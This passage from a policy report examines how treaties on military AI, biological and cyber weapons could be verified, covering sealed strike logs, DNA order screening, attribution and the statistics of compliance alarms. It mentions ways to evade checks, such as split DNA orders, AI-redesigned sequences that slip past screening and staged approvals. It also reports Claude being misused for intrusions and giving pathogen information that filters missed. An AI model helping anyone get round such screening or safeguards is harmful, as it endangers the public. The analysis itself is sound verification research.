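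Even if glass boxes worked, they couldn't show that the operator had recorded everything. The hashed records in data centres have the same weakness. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that auditors of civilian AI agents have to test whether a log is complete by comparing it with a record that the agent doesn't write.

### A disputed strike

Suppose a drone destroys four lorries in ten seconds. The state that lost them says no person could have chosen the targets so quickly and accuses its enemy of using an autonomous weapon. Both states belong to a treaty that requires a person to order each attack, and the drone and its control station carry glass boxes.

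According to the boxes, the operator gave the first order at 14:03:07 and the drone fired a second later. Three more orders followed, three seconds apart, each just before a shot. The inspectors received the hashes and times over a secure link that night, before anyone had complained. Nine months later they asked for the records, and the attacking army handed over files that matched the hashes.

The inspectors now know that the army has not changed its records since that night. They also know that the control station sent four orders, each before a shot, using the keys of a particular operator and commander. If the records also show which lorry each order referred to, the army has met its duty as the treaty words it. Zhao stresses the need for this last detail in a civilian example, where approval for an AI agent to send an email counts only if it covers the particular recipient and attachment.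 Without the same requirement for weapons, an officer could say "go" at two o'clock and claim to have approved everything the drone did that afternoon.

The match doesn't show who pressed the button, which Gubrud and Altmann admit is difficult to prove because one person can borrow another's key. It also doesn't rule out a staged recording, in which software chose the moment to fire and told the operator when to press.

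It also does not show whether the operator made a judgement. The video might show that the software drew a box around each lorry, labelled it "military vehicle, 94 per cent" and prompted the operator for approval, which the operator gave within two seconds. The operator may have recognised the lorries at once, or may have stopped checking the software's suggestions weeks earlier. According to Zhao, even access to every record would not reveal what the approver understood.

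This gap is serious because people often defer to machines. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) describes a strike on a school where people relied on an algorithm that missed that the site had been in civilian use for over a decade. A log of that strike might still have contained a valid human command. More capable AI may make such cases more common. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns of systems that make battlefield decisions and need people only for final approval.

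Negotiators could base a rule on something they can measure, such as time, instead of on judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a US law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. The operator in the example would have broken such a rule, and the sealed record would prove it. But an operator could comply with the rule by waiting five seconds without looking at the screen.

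Gubrud and Altmann set a higher standard, under which commanders must hold fire unless they have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The record could show whether that information was on the screen. An army could also insert deliberately wrong recommendations into exercises and count how many its operators reject. Rejecting most of them would be better evidence of judgement than recorded button presses, although operators may be more careful when they know they are in an exercise.

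### Attacks missing from the log

The inspectors in this example could check only attacks that the army had recorded. An army that wanted to use autonomous weapons would probably use drones it had never registered, and a random check of recorded attacks would miss their attacks. To show that a person ordered every attack, inspectors would need a separate list of attacks to compare with the army's records.

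In a war, the other side can provide such a list, because it knows when and where it was hit. If it can show that a drone struck a depot on a certain night and the attacker's log has no order for the strike, inspectors have good grounds for suspicion. But the victim may lie or confuse a drone with a missile.

Kallenborn describes how investigators could look for signs of autonomy without the owner's help, such as reactions faster than a person's or swarms too large for human operators to direct. Finding that a wrecked drone had no means of receiving commands would be strong evidence that it acted alone. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a large group flying a programmed route can look like an autonomous swarm.

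The best-known accusation shows how hard it is to check whether a person ordered an attack. In March 2021, a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had hunted down retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could carry the technology. If the drone's users had kept a sealed log and agreed to release it, the log could have helped settle whether anyone had sent the drone an order.

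### Measures for systems too secret to inspect

No army is likely to put a rival's glass box in its nuclear command centre. For such systems, states can still use confidence-building measures.

The easiest check is to read a state's declared doctrine. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Other states can cite this requirement to the US government if American forces appear to ignore it. However, the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, sees a gap between the authority a commander holds and what an autonomous system does in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

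States can also notify each other of what they own. Altmann suggests exchanging photographs and dimensions of remotely controlled weapons, as European states already do for some conventional arms, and letting observers watch manoeuvres. He also suggests using sealed records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes and confirming that a recording is authentic if a state chooses to release it. States would presumably release only favourable recordings, but these would still help them answer false accusations.

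Argüello recommends voluntary joint simulations of malfunctions, unauthorised updates and cyber intrusions, along with agreed contacts for reporting real incidents. These exercises don't require either side to reveal a real system. Officers who had rehearsed a malfunction together might be slower to assume that a real one was an attack.

Most current diplomacy between Washington and Beijing is of this kind. Two weeks before the Shenzhen summit, Lonergan (2026) noted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the AI dialogue and incident channel announced in September have no means of verification or enforcement. She therefore doesn't count them as arms control and would judge them by whether they make accidental escalation less likely. The same standard suits the Shenzhen understanding, which has no verification either, although it sounds more like a limit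 on weapons.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made more specific proposals in September. Each set out a national perspective in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both belong to a group of American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises their ideas.

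Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide independently on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the term for different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

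### Whether to settle for softer measures

The best argument for these measures is that they address a danger that verification would not remove. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. This could happen even if both countries had kept every promise. They would need a quick explanation from each other, and a sealed log released nine months later would come too late to help.

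Softer measures also reveal few secrets, so governments can start on them now. The War on the Rocks essay on AI monitoring makes a similar case for agreements that only provide warning. Such agreements are weaker than limits on what AI can do, but they make surprises less damaging and let both sides keep developing the technology.

States also keep some promises that nobody checks. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, and the Alva Myrdal Centre found that 40 per cent of the weapons regulated in 128 arms-control treaties had no oversight. These precedents are weaker than they look, because an army gives up little by not blinding its enemies, whereas Altmann thinks an autonomous weapon's faster reactions could decide a fight between equal opponents. If such weapons were restricted, each side would have much more reason to cheat and to fear that the other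 was cheating.

cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from a European policy think tank, makes this the main objection. It argues that Western rules on human control make strategic sense only alongside international commitments that others can verify. Otherwise, the states that follow the rules bear the costs and get little in return. This is persuasive about a duty to approve every attack, which could slow an army down in battle. It has less force for nuclear weapons, because a government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, whatever its rival does.

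Hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. An automated cyber exchange could escalate within minutes, so a hotline for AI incidents would need duty officers on both sides who could say "this was not an order, and we are investigating" without first asking permission. Even then, the other side could not check the answer before deciding whether to retaliate.

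## Checking for biological and cyber weapons activity directly

A government that used AI to design a virus would at first have only a digital file. To turn the design into a weapon, its scientists would have to obtain the DNA, make and grow the virus, test it and find a way to spread it. Even if inspectors couldn't find the two servers that produced the design, they could watch for these later steps, which require materials, equipment and people. They wouldn't need to prove that AI had helped, because developing a biological weapon violates the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) whether or not AI was used. A cyberattack has fewer later steps, and outsiders usually can't observe any of them before the attack.

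### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975 and has never had an inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022 about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an inquiry.

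The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that also made ordinary vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American intelligence agencies suspected the real cause but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Even a deadly accident, an unusually visible sign of a secret programme, left room for an innocent explanation until insiders revealed what had been happening.

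In the 1990s the convention's members began negotiating a legally binding protocol with declarations and visits. The talks ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the visits would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its research on defence against biological weapons without catching cheats. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, in a field where lawful and unlawful work look especially alike.

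Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with verification as one of its seven topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, describes the group's August 2026 meeting. By the end, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of a draft report, either formally or in informal talks. The draft could still fail because the group works by consensus, so any member can block the whole text, and Russia and Iran had both raised objections at recent sessions. On verification, the draft would set up another group to discuss a system rather than create one, and delegates were still arguing over what that group could consider and whether any result could legally bind states.

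The working group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Its chair warned that if the conference only began a new process, members might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to put anything into effect.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) advised the convention's members to use the political opening instead of analysing the details.

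There were few details to analyse. *A very thin gruel indeed*, from the chemical and biological disarmament blog The Trench, explains that a serious initiative would normally have produced a concept note, a working paper or an official statement before the treaty meetings that December, but none appeared. The American delegation held a lunchtime event on 15 December, and its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. The members' annual meeting sat only on that day, because Russia had blocked its agenda.

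No public design seems to have followed. The proposal does not appear in the daily reports by CBW Events on the August 2026 session, although the chair spoke about scientists using AI to design new viruses. According to the reports, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. That fits poorly with a promise to lead on enforcement, though it is not a refusal.

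An AI system could still do useful work for the convention. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers using AI to monitor laboratory activity, classify dual-use exports and handle the reports that members submit. A system for comparing such information might work like this:

1. It collects members' annual declarations, along with scientific papers, patents and trade records, and translates them.
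2. It links each item to a particular laboratory.
3. It looks for mismatches, such as an undeclared laboratory whose staff publish on a dangerous pathogen, or a team that stops publishing just after buying large culture tanks.
4. Analysts review the mismatches and ask the state to explain them.

Revill argues in *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* that technology developed since 2001 may allow checks that were not feasible then. This is plausible for the first three steps. The fourth depends on the state's cooperation, and many members don't even submit their annual declarations.

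Suppose a country has 5,000 biology laboratories, five of which do weapons work. If the system flags four of those five and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, analysts get a list of 54 laboratories, 50 of them innocent. That list would be very useful to inspectors who could visit all 54. Without a right to visit, the analysts can only write to the laboratories and compare their replies. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly concludes that AI could help members compare and interpret information but can't supply a verification regime they haven't agreed to.

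"Everyone can trust" may be the hardest part of Trump's promise to keep. Neither Beijing nor Washington would accept an accusation based on the output of the other's closed model. Even if they agreed to use an open-weight model, they would also have to agree on which records to give it, and a secret laboratory might not appear in any of them.

### Screening DNA orders

Scientists who want a stretch of DNA often order it from a company, which makes it from the sequence they send. This gives someone outside the laboratory a chance to notice a dangerous design before it becomes physical material. Screening has four steps:

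1. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. **Customer check.** The company verifies who the customer is. If the sequence raises concern, it also looks into the customer's institution and the intended use.
3. **Decision.** The company fills, delays or refuses the order, and may report it to the authorities.
4. **Record.** The company keeps the details, so that investigators can later trace who received what.

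Many companies run these checks voluntarily. Gammack, who heads one, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that competitors who skip the checks may win the business.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter DNA screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and keep records for at least eight years. The screening software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from applying for more for up to five years. Older guidance, described in ASPR's *synthetic nucleic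 acid screening*, also recommends recording any later transfer of dangerous sequences between laboratories.

The most interesting change for verification is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the software and the suppliers itself, whereas the earlier system relied largely on companies vouching for themselves. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, and NTI notes that NIST can only carry out its duties if it gets the funding.

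*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, quotes two biosecurity experts on other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that someone could split an order into pieces below the 50-nucleotide limit and spread them among several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers new benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory, but not the many already in use. She adds that scientists can alter a pathogen's DNA in other ways without ordering any.

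AI may also weaken the sequence check, because it can help redesign a dangerous protein so that its genetic sequence no longer resembles anything in the database. Gammack therefore wants better software as well as compulsory screening. To detect split orders, companies could share the orders they flag, and analysts might then recognise a pattern that no single company could see. RAND (2026) recommends shared detection as one of nine layers of defence, and warns that several layers lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

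### ChinaTalk's case for a joint rule

A customer whom an American company turns away may order from a company abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, but it doesn't explain who counted them or how, so the figure is best treated as rough. China's share of providers may also differ greatly from its share of the DNA produced. The article's estimate that firms with roughly 80 per cent of global capacity already screen voluntarily may matter more. BGI and GenScript, two of the biggest Chinese-linked providers, belong to the industry group whose members promise to screen. The danger is mostly in the remaining fifth of capacity, where a terrorist would need to find only one careless supplier.

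ChinaTalk argues for putting DNA screening on the agenda of the US–China AI talks because it is narrow and would cost AI developers almost nothing. Neither government wants a pandemic to start on its territory. China releases many open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, so a later check on physical DNA is more useful to it. Chinese companies may also find customer checks easier because the country already has extensive systems for verifying identity.

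The article's best argument is that screening DNA orders requires less trust than most arms-control agreements. A state that screens orders at home becomes safer even if its rival does nothing, whereas under those agreements a state that keeps its promise falls behind if its rival cheats. Washington and Beijing could therefore each start alone and show the other what they had done, which ChinaTalk calls demonstrated cooperation.

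American and Chinese officials could also test the result without entering a laboratory, by jointly placing disguised orders for agreed test sequences with companies in both countries. If a company caught all 300 of 300 such orders, the officials could say with 95 per cent confidence that it missed fewer than about 1 per cent of orders like those. Few other AI-related promises can be tested so cheaply. But the test would only show how companies treat ordinary customers, and they might treat a government laboratory differently.

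### Why screening constrains a state much less

Screening relies on someone being able to refuse a scientist's request for DNA. A lone extremist can't easily get around that person, but a government can. It could order a company to fill the request and keep quiet, or make the DNA in its own laboratories. The new American rule requires benchtop DNA synthesis machines to block any job that approved software hasn't authorised, but a state could build a machine without that lock or keep using an old one. Many states also already have collections of dangerous pathogens, so their scientists might not need to order any DNA.

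The reporting step has a similar flaw, because flagged orders go to the national authorities. If those authorities are running the weapons programme, the warning reaches the people who placed the order. A treaty could require reports to go to an international body as well, but companies would object to sharing their customers' research, and the state could exempt its own laboratories on security grounds.

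RAND accepts that a state programme is a harder target than an individual and thinks higher costs and a greater risk of getting caught are more likely to discourage it. Catching one would mean watching for later signs, such as culture tanks too large for a laboratory's declared work, outdoor tests of sprays, or soldiers being vaccinated against a rare disease. All of these could have innocent explanations. Vaccine factories need large tanks, and a country that fears a biological attack has good reason to vaccinate its soldiers.

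American intelligence agencies already suspect that China is using research on seafood poisoning as cover for developing weapons from marine toxins, according to The Washington Times (2025). China denies having biological weapons. Both protecting people from these toxins and making weapons from them would require researchers to produce the toxins and learn how they act on the body. Knowing whether the researchers had used AI would not show which purpose the work served.

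### James Lewis's objections

Lewis argued in a CEPA article on 31 August 2026 that calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". His first reason is that rivals negotiate seriously only when they share a fear, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously. The dialogue that the United States and China announced a few weeks later is partial evidence against his view of China, but it doesn't show that the two countries share a fear. Nothing comparable has happened with Russia, whose conduct in Geneva supports Lewis's view.

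He also argues that each additional participant makes agreement harder, while an agreement without China would be worth little. This is less of a problem for DNA screening, because two countries can begin without waiting for the rest. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. Nobody has found a similar way to get secret state laboratories to adopt standards.

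He also worries that China might enter talks to slow American progress. He recalls that in talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. That is a good reason to be careful with limits on computing power, since the two countries have very different numbers of chips. A rule that every DNA company must check its orders gives neither side much to manipulate.

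Amending the BWC, as Lewis suggests, would not by itself give it inspectors. The 42 countries and the European Union in the Australia Group (2026) coordinate export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The group could help control sales of equipment such as synthesisers. But China and Russia are not members, and both can make much of what they need at home.

More surprisingly, he argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this. He overstates the history when he says that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. Japanese forces spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. But he is right that these weapons have rarely appealed to armies. This makes an agreement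 easier, because a state has less reason to cheat if it is giving up a weapon it would hardly dare to use. The Soviet programme is the obvious counterexample. AI may also change the incentives, since a weapons designer might use it to make a pathogen more predictable.

His remaining objection is that verification from a distance is difficult without the host's consent. For state programmes, this one has no good answer.

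### The bombed factory in Khartoum

Lewis cites the US bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan to show how badly remote evidence can mislead. The United States attacked the plant deliberately and alleged a link to chemical weapons, but Lewis writes that it was bombed "inadvertently" after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to biological weapons.

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa plant in Khartoum. American officials said that soil collected near the plant contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also alleged links between the plant and Osama bin Laden. Critics replied that the factory made medicines and that one soil sample was weak evidence, because a laboratory might have confused EMPTA with a similar compound or the chemical might have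 come from elsewhere. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, but the United States opposed it, and it never took place. The US government unfroze the plant owner's assets in 1999 after he sued, and it has never published evidence that settled the question.

The sample might have been useful as a reason for a visit. Within a few days, an inspector could have taken more samples inside the building, examined the production lines and read the delivery records. The missiles destroyed much of that evidence.

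An accusation about biological weapons could easily rest on weaker evidence. EMPTA has few plausible innocent sources, whereas the bacterium that causes anthrax lives naturally in the soil of many countries. If scientists were suspected of designing a pathogen with AI but not yet making it, there would be no trace of it in the soil.

### Cyber weapons before and after use

A cyber weapon is mostly knowledge of a software flaw, together with code that exploits it. It fits on a laptop and needs no factory. Companies use very similar tools to test their own defences, and an AI system that searches for flaws does the same work whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them.

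Inspecting a cyber weapon would also make it useless. If China showed American inspectors an unknown flaw in a widely used router, the manufacturer could fix the flaw, and the weapon that used it would stop working. Missiles, by contrast, still work after inspectors count them. Even a state that kept all its promises would therefore refuse to show inspectors its cyber weapons, and a list it wrote itself would prove very little.

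The main check is attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack after it has happened. Investigators study the malicious code, the servers it contacted and the accounts the attackers used, then compare these with earlier attacks. Intelligence agencies may add intercepted messages or information from a spy, but they rarely publish such evidence.

Attackers can plant false clues. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of its code seemed to point to North Korea. Researchers later found that someone had imitated North Korean work, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. AI could make such deception easier because an agent can write in any language and work at all hours, so an attacker's language and working hours may no longer give them away.

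Correctly attributing a cyberattack would provide only part of the evidence needed to verify an AI treaty. Under Sisson's proposal that only humans should start certain AI-enabled cyberattacks, investigators would also need to learn who gave the order, and the code on the victim's computers rarely shows that. Very fast activity might suggest an AI agent, but ordinary automated programs are fast too. A government could also say that a company's agent had acted without its knowledge, and OpenAI's intrusions in 2026 make that claim easier to believe.

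A ban on attacking particular targets, such as hospitals or nuclear command systems, would be much easier to check, because the victim can see that the attack happened. Investigators would still have to identify the culprit, but they would not have to prove that AI had chosen the target. However, a state that breaks into a power company's network may be spying or preparing to switch off the power, and the early stages of both look the same.

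### What AI companies can see

AI companies can see what people asked their models to do, which is evidence that neither victims nor inspectors get. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. Each victim would have seen only the attempts on its own network. Anthropic could connect the victims through the accounts behind the requests and see how much of the work the AI had done. But it published few technical details that other investigators could have used to check its conclusion, and a company's word alone would not satisfy a government accused on that basis.

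The evidence for biology is more recent and harder to interpret. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons. Google described a single user who had tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon. To judge intent, Anthropic considered the pathogen, what the model could contribute, the user's country, institution and research experience, and any attempt to hide identity or location.

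Those clues are sensible, but an honest scientist in a country that Washington distrusts might match several of them, and a state programme working through a respected university could match almost none. In one case, Claude supplied information because the research focused on weakening a pathogen (attenuation), a normal step in developing some vaccines, and Anthropic's automatic filters did not block it. NTI observes that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent, and Anthropic's experience tends to support this.

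The reports also cover only activity on each company's own service, and Beijing would not expect an American company to expose an American operation as readily as a Chinese one. A government whose operators appeared in one of these reports could simply move them to a model of its own. The next report would then contain fewer cases, and readers could easily mistake the drop for restraint.

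## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether a state has complied

Most evidence about the use of AI, such as a fall in reported misuse, has more than one possible explanation. Someone therefore has to judge how likely a breach is, given everything known about the state, and whether that is likely enough to justify a response.

### Three checks and one alarm

This example uses invented numbers. A treaty bans undeclared training runs above a certain size, and inspectors rely on power meters, recomputation of sampled jobs and private interviews with staff. Suppose each check would catch a violation 40 per cent of the time, and the checks are independent, so that when one misses a violation the others are no more likely to miss it. All three would then miss about 22 per cent of violations (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and at least one would catch the other 78 per cent.

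Checks also raise alarms when nothing is wrong. Suppose the three checks together raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of complying states, and inspectors initially put the chance of cheating at 10 per cent. Of 1,000 such states, 100 would be cheating and 900 complying. The checks would flag 78 of the cheating states and 45 of the complying ones, so about 63 per cent of the flagged states would be cheating. Of the 877 states that set off no alarm, 22 would be cheating, or about 2.5 per cent.

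An alarm in this example is a good reason to investigate further, but more than a third of alarms would be false. The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 10 per cent, which no instrument can measure. Governments estimate it from a rival's past conduct, its motives and their own intelligence, and they can disagree in good faith.

| Chance of cheating before the checks | After an alarm | After no alarm |
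|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 63% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 94% | 19% |

Two officials can read the same evidence correctly and reach different conclusions because they began with different estimates of how likely cheating was. An official who starts at 50 per cent will treat an alarm as near-proof, and will still see almost a one-in-five chance of cheating after a clean result. One who starts at 1 per cent will think the same alarm is probably a mistake.

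Inspectors could reduce false alarms by waiting until two of the three checks indicated a violation. If each check has the same false-alarm rate, and false alarms are also independent, about 98 per cent of these double alarms would be correct. But inspectors would catch only 35 per cent of violations. A sensible treaty might let a single alarm justify a question or a visit, and require two before a public accusation.

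### When every check relies on the same false list

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its six layers of verification "largely independent". This seems right for many kinds of failure, since a backdoor in a chip doesn't help an engineer lie in an interview. But the layers are much less independent when a state's declaration is false. In the invented example, inspectors use the state's own list of data centres to choose where to put meters, which jobs to recompute and whom to interview. If the forbidden run takes place in a building missing from the list, they carry out all three checks in the wrong places.

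The chance of catching the run then falls from 78 per cent to zero, except by a false alarm. Alarms occur 5 per cent of the time whether or not the state is cheating, so inspectors learn nothing from either an alarm or a clean result, and the chance of cheating stays at 10 per cent. Inspectors who wrongly believed that their checks were independent would put it at 2.5 per cent after a clean result.

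Inspectors wouldn't normally know which kind of cheating they faced. If half of all cheats would use an undeclared building, the three checks would catch about 42 per cent of violations, and a clean result would lower the chance of cheating only to about 6 per cent. A fourth check at the declared sites would help little. Inspectors would gain more by replacing one of the three with a check that starts from other evidence, such as a comparison of chip sales with declared chips. If that check also caught 40 per cent of violations, a clean result would lower the chance of cheating to between 6 and 7 per cent even if every cheat used an undeclared building.

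### Who gives the verdict

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear weapons field, think AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. They describe the IAEA's work as checking that activity within a state's civilian nuclear programme is civilian. In arms control between states, by contrast, the parties themselves decide whether what they have seen complies with the agreed rules. Washington and Moscow had no higher authority to judge compliance, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would probably have none either. The UN Security Council could not take that role, because all three states can veto its decisions.

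In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks essay discussed earlier, Daley (2026) proposes separating fact-finding from decisions about how to respond. A technical secretariat governed jointly by the parties would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request managed access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow. This is sensible, though a secretariat with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese could easily deadlock over an ambiguous case. Rather than vote on guilt, it might do better to publish its findings, how confident each side's experts were and why they disagreed.

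The Alva Myrdal Centre suggests an AI Treaty Organization that would monitor continuously and automatically trigger inspections of anything anomalous. Automatic triggers would spare governments the awkwardness of accusing each other. That awkwardness may be one reason no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by 2025. The drawback is false alarms. If the invented system ran once a month with independent results, an honest state would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. Negotiators would have to make the resulting visits routine enough that nobody treated them as accusations.

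Even a competent organisation would struggle to verify that a government was keeping its promise to police its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their study doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If American officials reported that they had punished a company for an undeclared run, China would need a way to find out whether the punishment was real and whether the officials had missed other violations.

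### Following up an alarm

A follow-up could go roughly like this:

1. The secretariat tests its own equipment and looks for the same event in other records.
2. It asks the state for a private explanation by a fixed date.
3. If the explanation doesn't fit the evidence, inspectors visit under managed access.
4. They report what they found, what they could not settle and what the host refused to show.
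5. The governments decide on a response.

Military incidents may need a separate channel. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes making consultation and review after an incident part of the dialogue, and adapting existing defence channels to military AI. Officers in those channels already know each other and have some practice discussing dangerous encounters at sea and in the air.

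If a state refuses to cooperate, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty could presume a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or make refusal a breach in itself. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often an honest state would also refuse. Suppose that after the alarm in the invented example, 90 per cent of cheats would turn inspectors away, but only 30 per cent of honest states would. A refusal would then raise the chance of cheating from 63 to 84 per cent. If the alarm came from a military data centre, where 80 per cent of honest states might refuse, it would raise the chance only to 66 per cent. Making refusal a breach would settle the legal question, but inspectors still wouldn't know what was in the building.

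### How much warning is enough

The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material in time for other states to act, so it checks plutonium more often than uranium that still needs enriching. Timely detection matters at least as much for AI. Daley points out that if the other side discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, it learns of the violation too late to prevent it.

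Useful warning is the time left before a violation is complete, counted from when inspectors have confirmed an alarm. Suppose a forbidden run takes 100 days, the alarm comes on day 40 and the follow-up takes a month. The other side then has 30 days to respond. It could demand that the operator stop the run, but trade sanctions would take much longer to have an effect. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge the other side, and consequences that increase in steps, from extra inspections to losing access to the other side's market. Few technical proposals cover the response in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, analyze detection but leave open what response would deter a violation.

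For a ban on designing pathogens, useful warning has to come from detecting the laboratory work that follows the design. For a ban on autonomous attacks, checking an attack's log months later cannot prevent that attack, so it can deter attacks only by making punishment likely.

Warning time may also shrink during the life of a treaty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause in AI development by the United States and China. In the model, the time that the lagging country would need to catch up falls, and the pause remains worth supporting only while that time is longer than a critical window:

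critical window = temptation to break out ÷ the most both countries will pay for monitoring.

In one worked case, the window is 6.89 months and the pause lasts until month 18.9. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and verify that they are doing it, cooperation becomes more valuable to both, the window falls to 5.44 months, and the pause lasts until month 25.5. These figures are less precise than they look because they depend on assumed inputs. But the reasoning suggests that negotiators should set dates for reviewing the rules and the monitoring, because checks that gave enough warning when the treaty began may not do so two years later.

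### Daley's feedback loop

Better technology might seem bound to make agreement easier. Daley argues that in AI, improving one part of verification can make another part worse:

1. A state fears what its rival could learn from monitoring, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use this uncertainty to demand a stricter standard of proof.
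4. The stricter standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

AI can speed up each round, because better software finds both breaches and secrets in the same data. While its rival asks for more data, the inspected state also has to consider what future software might extract from stored data, so it will judge each request by the worst that could happen.

For the third step, Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. This method was real, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the digging and any other signs the tester left. Opponents of a test ban assumed ideal conditions for cheating and concluded that nobody could verify the ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the method and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects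 similar arguments over how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect, how fast and with what probability. Some objections will expose real defects, but others will be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as engineering requirements.

The argument is convincing about tools that collect a lot, such as network taps and usage logs, but it applies less to tools that report very little. The neutron detector used under the INF Treaty gave inspectors more assurance and exposed almost nothing new, so the loop never started. Daley offers no case in which better monitoring made an agreement collapse, and the test-ban history supports only the claim that politicians exploit technical doubt. Whether the loop occurs in AI depends mostly on whether engineers can build an equally narrow detector for computing.

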